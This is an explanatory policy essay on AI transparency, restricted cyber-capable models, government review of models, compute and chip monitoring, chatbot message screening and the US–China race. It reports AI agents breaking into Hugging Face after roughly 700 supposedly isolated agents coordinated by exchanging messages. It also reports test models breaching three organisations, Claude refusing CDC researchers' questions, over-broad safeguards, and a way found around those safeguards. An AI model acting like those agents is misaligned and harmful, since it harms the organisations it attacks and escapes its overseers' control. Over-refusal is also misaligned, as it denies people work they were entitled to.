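*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the average score had fallen to about 40. This average is not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because the 2025 edition added harder questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six companies appear in all three editions.

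| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The six fell by 11 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with about 18 for the whole field, so newcomers account for some of the decline. The new questions also account for some of it, but how much is unknown.

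Companies' 2025 transparency scores run against the critics' explanation, though thirteen companies are too few to prove much. If fear of catastrophe were causing the secrecy, the companies that talk most about catastrophe should be the most secretive, but Anthropic scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. Meta, whose chief AI scientist had spent years ridiculing extinction fears, lost nearly half its points, and xAI scored 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although both publish model weights.

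Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their products, and the effects of that use. Secrecy about computing power could have a safety motive. Secrecy about data is easier to explain by copyright than by safety, because a developer that lists the books it copied gives evidence to the authors suing it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such a case.

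### Who could use Mythos Preview and Astra

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

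Eleven outside organisations joined the project at launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it would later charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), an independent developer writing on launch day, called the partners "a very restricted set".

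In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The project's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of these. Anthropic still planned to prioritise safety testers, among other groups.

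In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan called the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have the weakest defences. They compared it with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, anyone can download them, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. But Mythos Preview also wrote working attacks for many of the flaws it found, almost without human help, whereas fuzzers leave that step to the attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Both sides therefore see the restriction as a temporary advantage for those with access, but they disagree about who should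 have it.

Anthropic said it restricted access because of the risk of cyberattacks. It warned of severe damage to economies, public safety and national security, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new members' code could affect more than 100 million people. Harm on that scale is close to catastrophe, but security companies worried about such attacks long before people feared losing control of AI. Anthropic had commercial reasons too, since restricted access lets a company ration an expensive model and win large customers. But it gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which a company mainly trying to keep its lead would have avoided.

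Anthropic released the same class of model to the public about two months later as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On June 2, Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. The safeguards it released later that month were strong, but many users complained that they blocked too much.

By late 2026 most people lost very little from the restrictions on Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for the restricted one. Security and biology researchers lose much more unless they pass Anthropic's vetting. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, and the restricted model's starting price has fallen to about a third of Mythos Preview's. Safeguards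 in commercial models also hampered Hugging Face's own investigation of the July break-in.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. It began releasing the model in September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a security programme called Daybreak.

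Concern about catastrophe had a more direct role here. OpenAI had classified Astra at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework, which it wrote to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier, so it would have had legal and reputational reasons to withhold a better hacking tool even without the framework.

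### Secret rules for government review

Washington's part in these releases has been harder to see. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing new models, but he postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a weaker version on June 2. It cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, which added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

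The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

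Agencies finished the detailed framework by early August, but the White House declined to publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework was not classified, although the test and the threshold were. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that companies outside the White House meetings did not know what the framework contained. Its sources described the main terms. The framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. While the government reviewed a model, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. The framework did not restrict open models after release.

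Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It also set no public standard for reporting incidents (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026), even though the Hugging Face break-in had just shown why one might be useful.

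The government's main concern was hacking, which was the only ability the classified test measured. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as a reaction to cybersecurity risks. Governments have classified their knowledge of software weaknesses for decades. Fear of catastrophe may have contributed indirectly, because the order came eight weeks after Anthropic, a company founded on such fears, announced Mythos Preview.

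The government also showed that it could restrict access to AI models without explaining why. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export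 controls on AI models.

A bill introduced in November, which Congress has not passed, comes closer to catastrophe-driven policy. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release, and reviewers would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or with cyberattacks. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. That would prevent the endless delays that critics of licensing fear.

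### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a sign of growing government control over AI, came out of a dispute over military contracts. In late 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

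Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026. If it refused, he said, he might designate it a supply-chain risk, which treats a company as a threat to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model, which treats it as essential. Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

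Two courts have since disagreed, ruling under different statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The company could not access Claude once the military had deployed it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent, only that officials reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request in November (Foretek,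 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The department wanted fewer limits on a powerful model, and Anthropic's ordinary customers kept their access. Concerns about catastrophe played a minor part in the case in two ways. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If those questions were about pathogens, a safeguard against biological weapons may have caused the refusals, which Anthropic later dealt with. A Trump-aligned think tank also used the company's warnings about frontier AI against it in a brief (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

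Kapoor and Narayanan are right that officials can use broad national security powers against an AI company. But the designation did not come from safety policy, and it reduced openness by discouraging talk about safety. The California court listed chilled speech among its consequences.

### What safety work has made public

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI behaviour comes from people who worry about it. Developers publish safety frameworks, in some cases now because the law requires it. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had American officials, the British government's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. It then published the main result, which was that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

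Incident reports have revealed more. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A company concerned only with competition would have had little reason to volunteer any of this. But both companies chose what to release, and Anthropic's disclosure came months after the earliest breach.

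Some secrecy is also meant to be temporary. Anthropic withheld most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found until the software's maintainers could fix them. In the meantime, it published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, in this case the details of a flaw. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company has not altered the text. Security researchers used this method long before AI companies did.

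The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why, according to AP reporting carried in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The centre has no permanent director and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it stopped publishing under an administration far less interested in catastrophic risk than the one that created it.

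Safety concerns have probably added more to public knowledge than they have taken away. Developers would very likely have hidden their architectures and training data from competitors anyway, and without pressure over safety they would have published much less about how their models misbehave. But safety concerns have made independent checking harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI developers' claims on "institutional faith". Researchers need Anthropic's approval to use an unrestricted Mythos model before they can verify what the company reports about it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025.

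## Does monitoring computing power lead to surveillance?

There is no documented case of a government using a rule about computing power to spy on people's data. The rules motivated by fear of catastrophe had little chance to lead to such spying, because President Trump revoked the federal rule after less than 15 months and Governor Newsom vetoed the Californian one. Most of the remaining monitoring targets Chinese companies, and it is expanding. Chatbot companies do read some of their users' conversations, partly because they worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

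### Why governments watch computing power

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but computing power comes from chips, physical objects that few companies can make. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of the constitutional problems with such monitoring, adds that officials can measure computing power and that large models need it.

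Training a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 33,000 H100 chips running day and night. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 46 megawatts. That much hardware and power is hard to hide, and the owner of the data centre would certainly notice a customer using it.

Critics worry that monitoring will expand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread to smaller sites as training gets cheaper. Civil libertarians point out that the size of a computing job does not show whether it is dangerous, so they expect officials to eventually want to look inside it. The main proposals are listed below, from least to most intrusive.

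| Proposal | What an overseer would learn | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Who is training a very large model, and how they protect and test it | US duty revoked in January 2025; EU duty in force above 10^25 operations |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and who owns the renter | General US rule never finished; checks for Chinese ownership in force |
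| Chip location verification | Roughly where each exported chip is | In the final defence bill, which Congress had not passed |
| Inspection of workloads | What a customer is training, and possibly the data | Not adopted |
| Global treaty tracking chips | Where all advanced chips are and what large groups of them are doing | Not adopted |

Location verification reveals less about people than customer checks do, but it ranks higher here because it can put a monitoring device inside hardware that the customer owns.

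### Reports on large training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

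The order's reporting requirement involved little surveillance. Developers reported on themselves, so nobody had to look at customers' data, and few companies were large enough to be covered. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 x 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and that September proposed a rule to make them quarterly. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. The reports were confidential, so the public never learned what the government did with them.

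### The draft cloud rule

A second part of Biden's order concerned cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. It built on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule based on both orders. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

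Lu lists what a provider would have reported:

- the existence of the training run
- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment for the account
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 10,000 H100s from an American provider for 90 days. The provider bills for 21.6 million chip-hours, so it knows the size of the job. At a realistic 3.5 x 10^14 operations a second per chip, the total is about 2.7 x 10^25 operations, somewhat more than GPT-4 took. The draft left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, but if this run met them, the provider could fill in every item on the list from its own account records.

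But the draft's criteria also included whether the model could aid or automate malicious cyber activity. Billing records can't show this, because the same 21.6 million chip-hours could produce a video generator, a weather model or a model skilled at hacking. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the training data and code, or test the finished model.

Cloud providers often cannot see what their customers are computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the provider cannot read. To find out what a customer is doing, a provider could ask, guess, or build a way around its own encryption.

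The draft did not require the third option. As Lu points out, a provider had to report what it knew about but had no duty to scan its customers' work. The draft's examples of malicious activity included generating misinformation and tricking people into giving up passwords, which almost any large language model can do. A cautious provider might therefore have met the test by reporting every large foreign training run, so the likelier harm was a growing government file on foreign customers who had done nothing wrong.

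The rule would also have been easy to evade. A customer could split one big job into several small ones, use a shell company, or buy access to an account that had already passed the checks. Regulators would then be tempted to lower the threshold or demand more information.

The Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order and left his own 2021 order in place, but no general duty on American cloud providers followed. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar requirement. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to collect the identity, business purpose and payment details of any customer, foreign or American, who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement is the clearest example of a customer-monitoring rule meant to prevent catastrophe, and SB 53 left it out.

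### Where the Constitution might draw the line

Lu, who wrote her study as a student at Stanford Law School, thinks the government could probably collect facts about usage but would have great difficulty compelling access to the content of a customer's data.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that police could obtain the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled because the phone company recorded them for its own purposes. The Court distinguished the numbers from the conversation itself. Lu compares chip-hours, usage logs and payment records to dialled numbers.

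She compares encrypted training data to the contents of a locked briefcase. A customer who encrypts data has tried to keep it private. In rulings on mobile phones in 2014 and phone location records in 2018, the Supreme Court showed that it would protect large stores of digital information. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

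The amendment also does not stop a private company from searching its own systems and giving the police what it finds, unless the company is acting for the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law makes online platforms report such images when they find them, but does not make them look. For that reason, an appeals court held in 2020 that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned files. The draft cloud rule also required reports but not searches. A rule that ordered providers to examine training runs would be different, because the leading providers do not appear to examine them already for their own purposes.

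The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually accept a duty to report plain facts, such as a customer's address or the date of a training run. Whether a model could help hackers is partly a matter of opinion, so a duty to report on it would face stricter review. Lu thinks an order to write decryption software would probably fail, because code can be speech and the provider would be breaking a public promise of privacy. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the question. Some scholars reply that software that only performs a function isn't speech.

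Lu's distinction is a good answer to the claim that monitoring must lead to backdoors, because usage can be reported without access to content. She admits that regulators will catch less if they have less information. Her protections may also be weakest for the people whom actual rules affect. American rules on computing power have mostly concerned foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad.

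### Customer checks aimed at China

The customer checks that governments have adopted are part of American export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published conditions in the Federal Register for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. One required the Chinese buyer to check its own customers, to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

A much wider rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a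 parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule requires companies to investigate one another. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer has Chinese or other restricted owners. If the data centre won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that exporters may have to consider whether a permitted customer is training or providing models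 for a restricted company. A start-up in Jakarta that rents chips from a local data centre could therefore face questions about its own clients.

One exception depends on what the chips are doing. A data centre needs no licence to supply a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that online shops use to suggest products, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The bureau's definition excludes any system that generates new content, so an exporter needs to know the purpose of the customer's work to claim the exception. A signed statement from the customer may be enough, but the exception requires more information about workloads than the 2023 order did.

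The limit is also very low. A developer with 750 H100s would need about 12 years to train a model at the American threshold. Biden's order concerned clusters more than 130 times as powerful. This resembles the progression that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but cheaper training did not drive the change. Biden's order was meant to show officials who might be building the most capable models, while the new rule denies particular companies computing power for both training and running models.

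The department may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House had passed the bill, but it was not yet law when the department issued the rule.

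Other governments have started collecting information too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Customer checks do not help if somebody smuggles the chips. Location verification is meant to detect smuggling, and the most discussed method uses the speed of light.

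Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. If a chip were smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip to the Singapore server would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could make it look farther away by adding delay, but could not make it look closer without copying the key to a device near the server.

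These exchanges, called pings, reveal which chip answered, its maximum distance, and that it was switched on and connected. They don't reveal what the chip is doing or who is using it. They are also imprecise, since a chip in Singapore would look much the same as one just across the border in Malaysia. A chip that stays in its permitted location passes every test even if a Chinese company is renting it, which is why Washington also wanted a rule on remote access.

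The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some such check on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts pings or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the bill is too weak because smugglers could move chips before a scheduled inspection.

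The bill was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reported in *Business Standard* on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final text of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, which would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet released that text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

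### The argument over backdoors

Nvidia has attacked the idea of building controls into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied in a post that they did and argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches. He cited the Clipper chip, the US government's failed attempt in the 1990s to put a backdoor in encrypted telephones, and argued that hackers and hostile states can find any hidden entrance.

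Security researchers have made the same argument about encryption for decades. In 2015, a group of cryptographers including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest warned that giving governments special access would make systems more complex and so harder to secure.

The bill's supporters answer that they want only a chip's location, not access to its data or the power to switch it off. A signed reply to a ping fits that description and is not a backdoor in the usual sense, which is a way to get past a system's security. But the objection is stronger against software that runs with high privileges on every exported chip and accepts remote updates, because an attacker who controlled the updates could do far more than find the chip. The risk depends on how the Commerce Department implements the law, and using inventories or audits instead would avoid it.

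The chip industry also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, Eastland reported that on November 30 the company announced that many foreign firms that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

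Nvidia's software may reveal more than the bill requires. An optional monitoring tool the company announced in December 2025 also showed customers how busy their chips were and how much power they drew. If the compulsory version sends such data to Nvidia, a government auditor might be able to tell a long training run from ordinary use. Under Lu's distinction, that would still count as monitoring usage.

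### Inspecting workloads and tracking every chip

No government has adopted routine inspection of AI workloads. The best-known technical proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could later check that the recorded run produced the snapshot. A developer who had broken a limit on training would have to explain a snapshot that matched no declared run. Shavit designed the scheme to keep data and models confidential, but inspectors would still examine what a company trained, which the other measures avoid.

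The most sweeping plans for monitoring computing power come from people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares proposed banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A standard Nvidia server holds eight such chips, so a university laboratory with two servers would need international monitoring.

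Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that some campaigners want what the critics fear. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, correctly, that a ban on superintelligence cannot be enforced if nobody can detect violations. But their proposal has had almost no effect on law. No state has agreed to such a treaty, and the American rule closest to it in scale, the 750-chip limit, applies to computing power supplied to Chinese and other restricted companies.

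### Whom the rules have watched, and why

The lack of a documented case of surveillance is weak evidence that the measures are safe. Biden's reporting duty lasted little more than a year, and by early December the rule on overseas data centres was less than a month old. Companies' reports and licence applications are mostly confidential, so abuse could stay hidden for years.

Banking gives critics a better precedent than anything in AI. A 1970 law led to rules that make American banks report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold has not changed, and a dollar now buys less than an eighth of what it did then, so the rule covers much smaller payments in real terms. Banks also had to start reporting suspicious activity, and in 2023 they and other financial firms filed more than 4 million such reports. The coverage of a fixed threshold for computing power could widen in the same way.

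The banking rules were a response to tax evasion and organised crime, while rivalry with China explains most of the chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as closing a way around existing controls, and states that officials wrote it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, praised the rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race". Law firms also read the rule this way, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places it in a long economic and military struggle between the two countries.

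Catastrophic misuse is among the government's reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, alongside concerns about espionage, conventional weapons and disinformation. That is an old security worry that does not involve AI escaping human control. Supporters of the Chip Security Act had a more immediate motive. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) connects the sudden momentum in November to the Democrats' election victory and the espionage scandal around Nvidia.

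People worried about catastrophe helped make regulating computing power normal, and researchers among them developed many of the technical ideas. The US government would probably have controlled chips without them. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### Monitoring chatbot users

AI companies see far more of people's private lives than any rule on computing power would reveal, and they have increased their monitoring for several reasons.

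Fear of catastrophe is the main reason for one kind of monitoring, the screening of users' messages by AI companies. In May 2025 Anthropic began running automatic filters on Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, to detect requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such a filter has to examine every user's messages to find the few that matter. OpenAI introduced similar checks that year. In April 2025 it also announced that organisations might have to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it started a scheme that gives security professionals fuller access to hacking-related abilities once they prove their identity.

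Other monitoring responds to harm that is already happening. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. The same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. OpenAI later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, and adults the system mistakes for children can prove their age with a selfie or identity document. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier and decided not to tell the police. Canadian ministers demanded more reporting, and the company agreed to refer more cases.

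Governments can also obtain the data that companies keep. *Forbes* reported in October 2025 on the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts, in an investigation of child sexual abuse. Monitoring has clear benefits too. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had detected and stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

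The scanning of chatbot conversations is the best evidence that worry about catastrophe has led to surveillance, but that worry explains only part of the scanning. Email and social media companies scanned messages for criminal material long before chatbots existed, and pressure over suicide, violence and children would have pushed AI companies in the same direction. Worry about catastrophe did add filters for weapons. They run automatically and most users never notice them, but a false alarm can have lasting effects. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, compared with 30 days for unflagged chats from users who had not let it train on them. A biologist's legitimate question about a pathogen could therefore stay on record much longer than a request for a recipe.

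## Has fear of catastrophe fuelled the US–China AI race?

Some of the best-known arguments for the US–China AI race draw on fear of catastrophe, but that fear did not start the race, and it explains few of the policies that officials have adopted to win it. The United States began restricting China's supply of AI chips in October 2022, almost eight months before leading scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Since then, many of the loudest calls to beat China have come from people who think the extinction warnings are overblown.

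### How a warning becomes an argument for speed

If advanced AI could give one country decisive power over others, every government would have a strong reason to build it first, and rushing would leave less time for safety. Critics therefore worry that scientists who describe AI as the most powerful technology in history to make governments careful will instead make them hurry.

Most such warnings also include a reason to stop, because nobody may be able to control the finished system, and that danger threatens the winner as much as the loser. The table below shows how the reasons to race and to stop interact, using invented values of 100 for winning the race, -100 for losing it, and -1,000 for a disaster that strikes both countries. It assumes that the chance of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do, and that two racing countries are equally likely to win.

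| What happens | Value to one country if the chance of disaster is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | -50 | -200 |
| Only this country races | 45 | -120 |
| Only the rival races | -145 | -280 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |

If the risk is 5%, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the risk is 20%, it should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. With these values, holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the risk passes about 9%. Persuading a government that AI is enormously powerful and only slightly dangerous therefore encourages a race, while persuading it that the danger is high gives it a reason to seek an agreement, as long as each side can check that the other is keeping it.

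Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a fuller argument of this kind in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper published around the turn of 2025. They called the situation a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. They also argued that the belief used to justify a race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, undermines the case for racing, because a rival that was falling behind might attack before the leader developed it.

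### Safety writers who want a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, published the most widely read case for racing in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI could be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would then improve itself quickly. He argued that whoever led at that point would have an overwhelming military advantage, comparable to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to take over the effort in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

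Aschenbrenner took the danger seriously. He had worked on controlling superhuman systems at OpenAI, and he thought the problem was solvable but that a rushed attempt could fail. He wanted a lead over China of years rather than months so that American developers could stop and fix problems. He also wanted Washington to use its lead to offer Beijing a deal, with shared benefits in return for limits on the technology. But a rival reading this has little reason to wait for the offer, and if China speeds up in response, the lead he wanted for safety shrinks.

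Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar case. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that chip controls would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. His September 2026 proposal that leading companies slow down together fits this argument. A company can slow down more safely if its competitors abroad lack chips, so his plan for caution depends on holding another country back.

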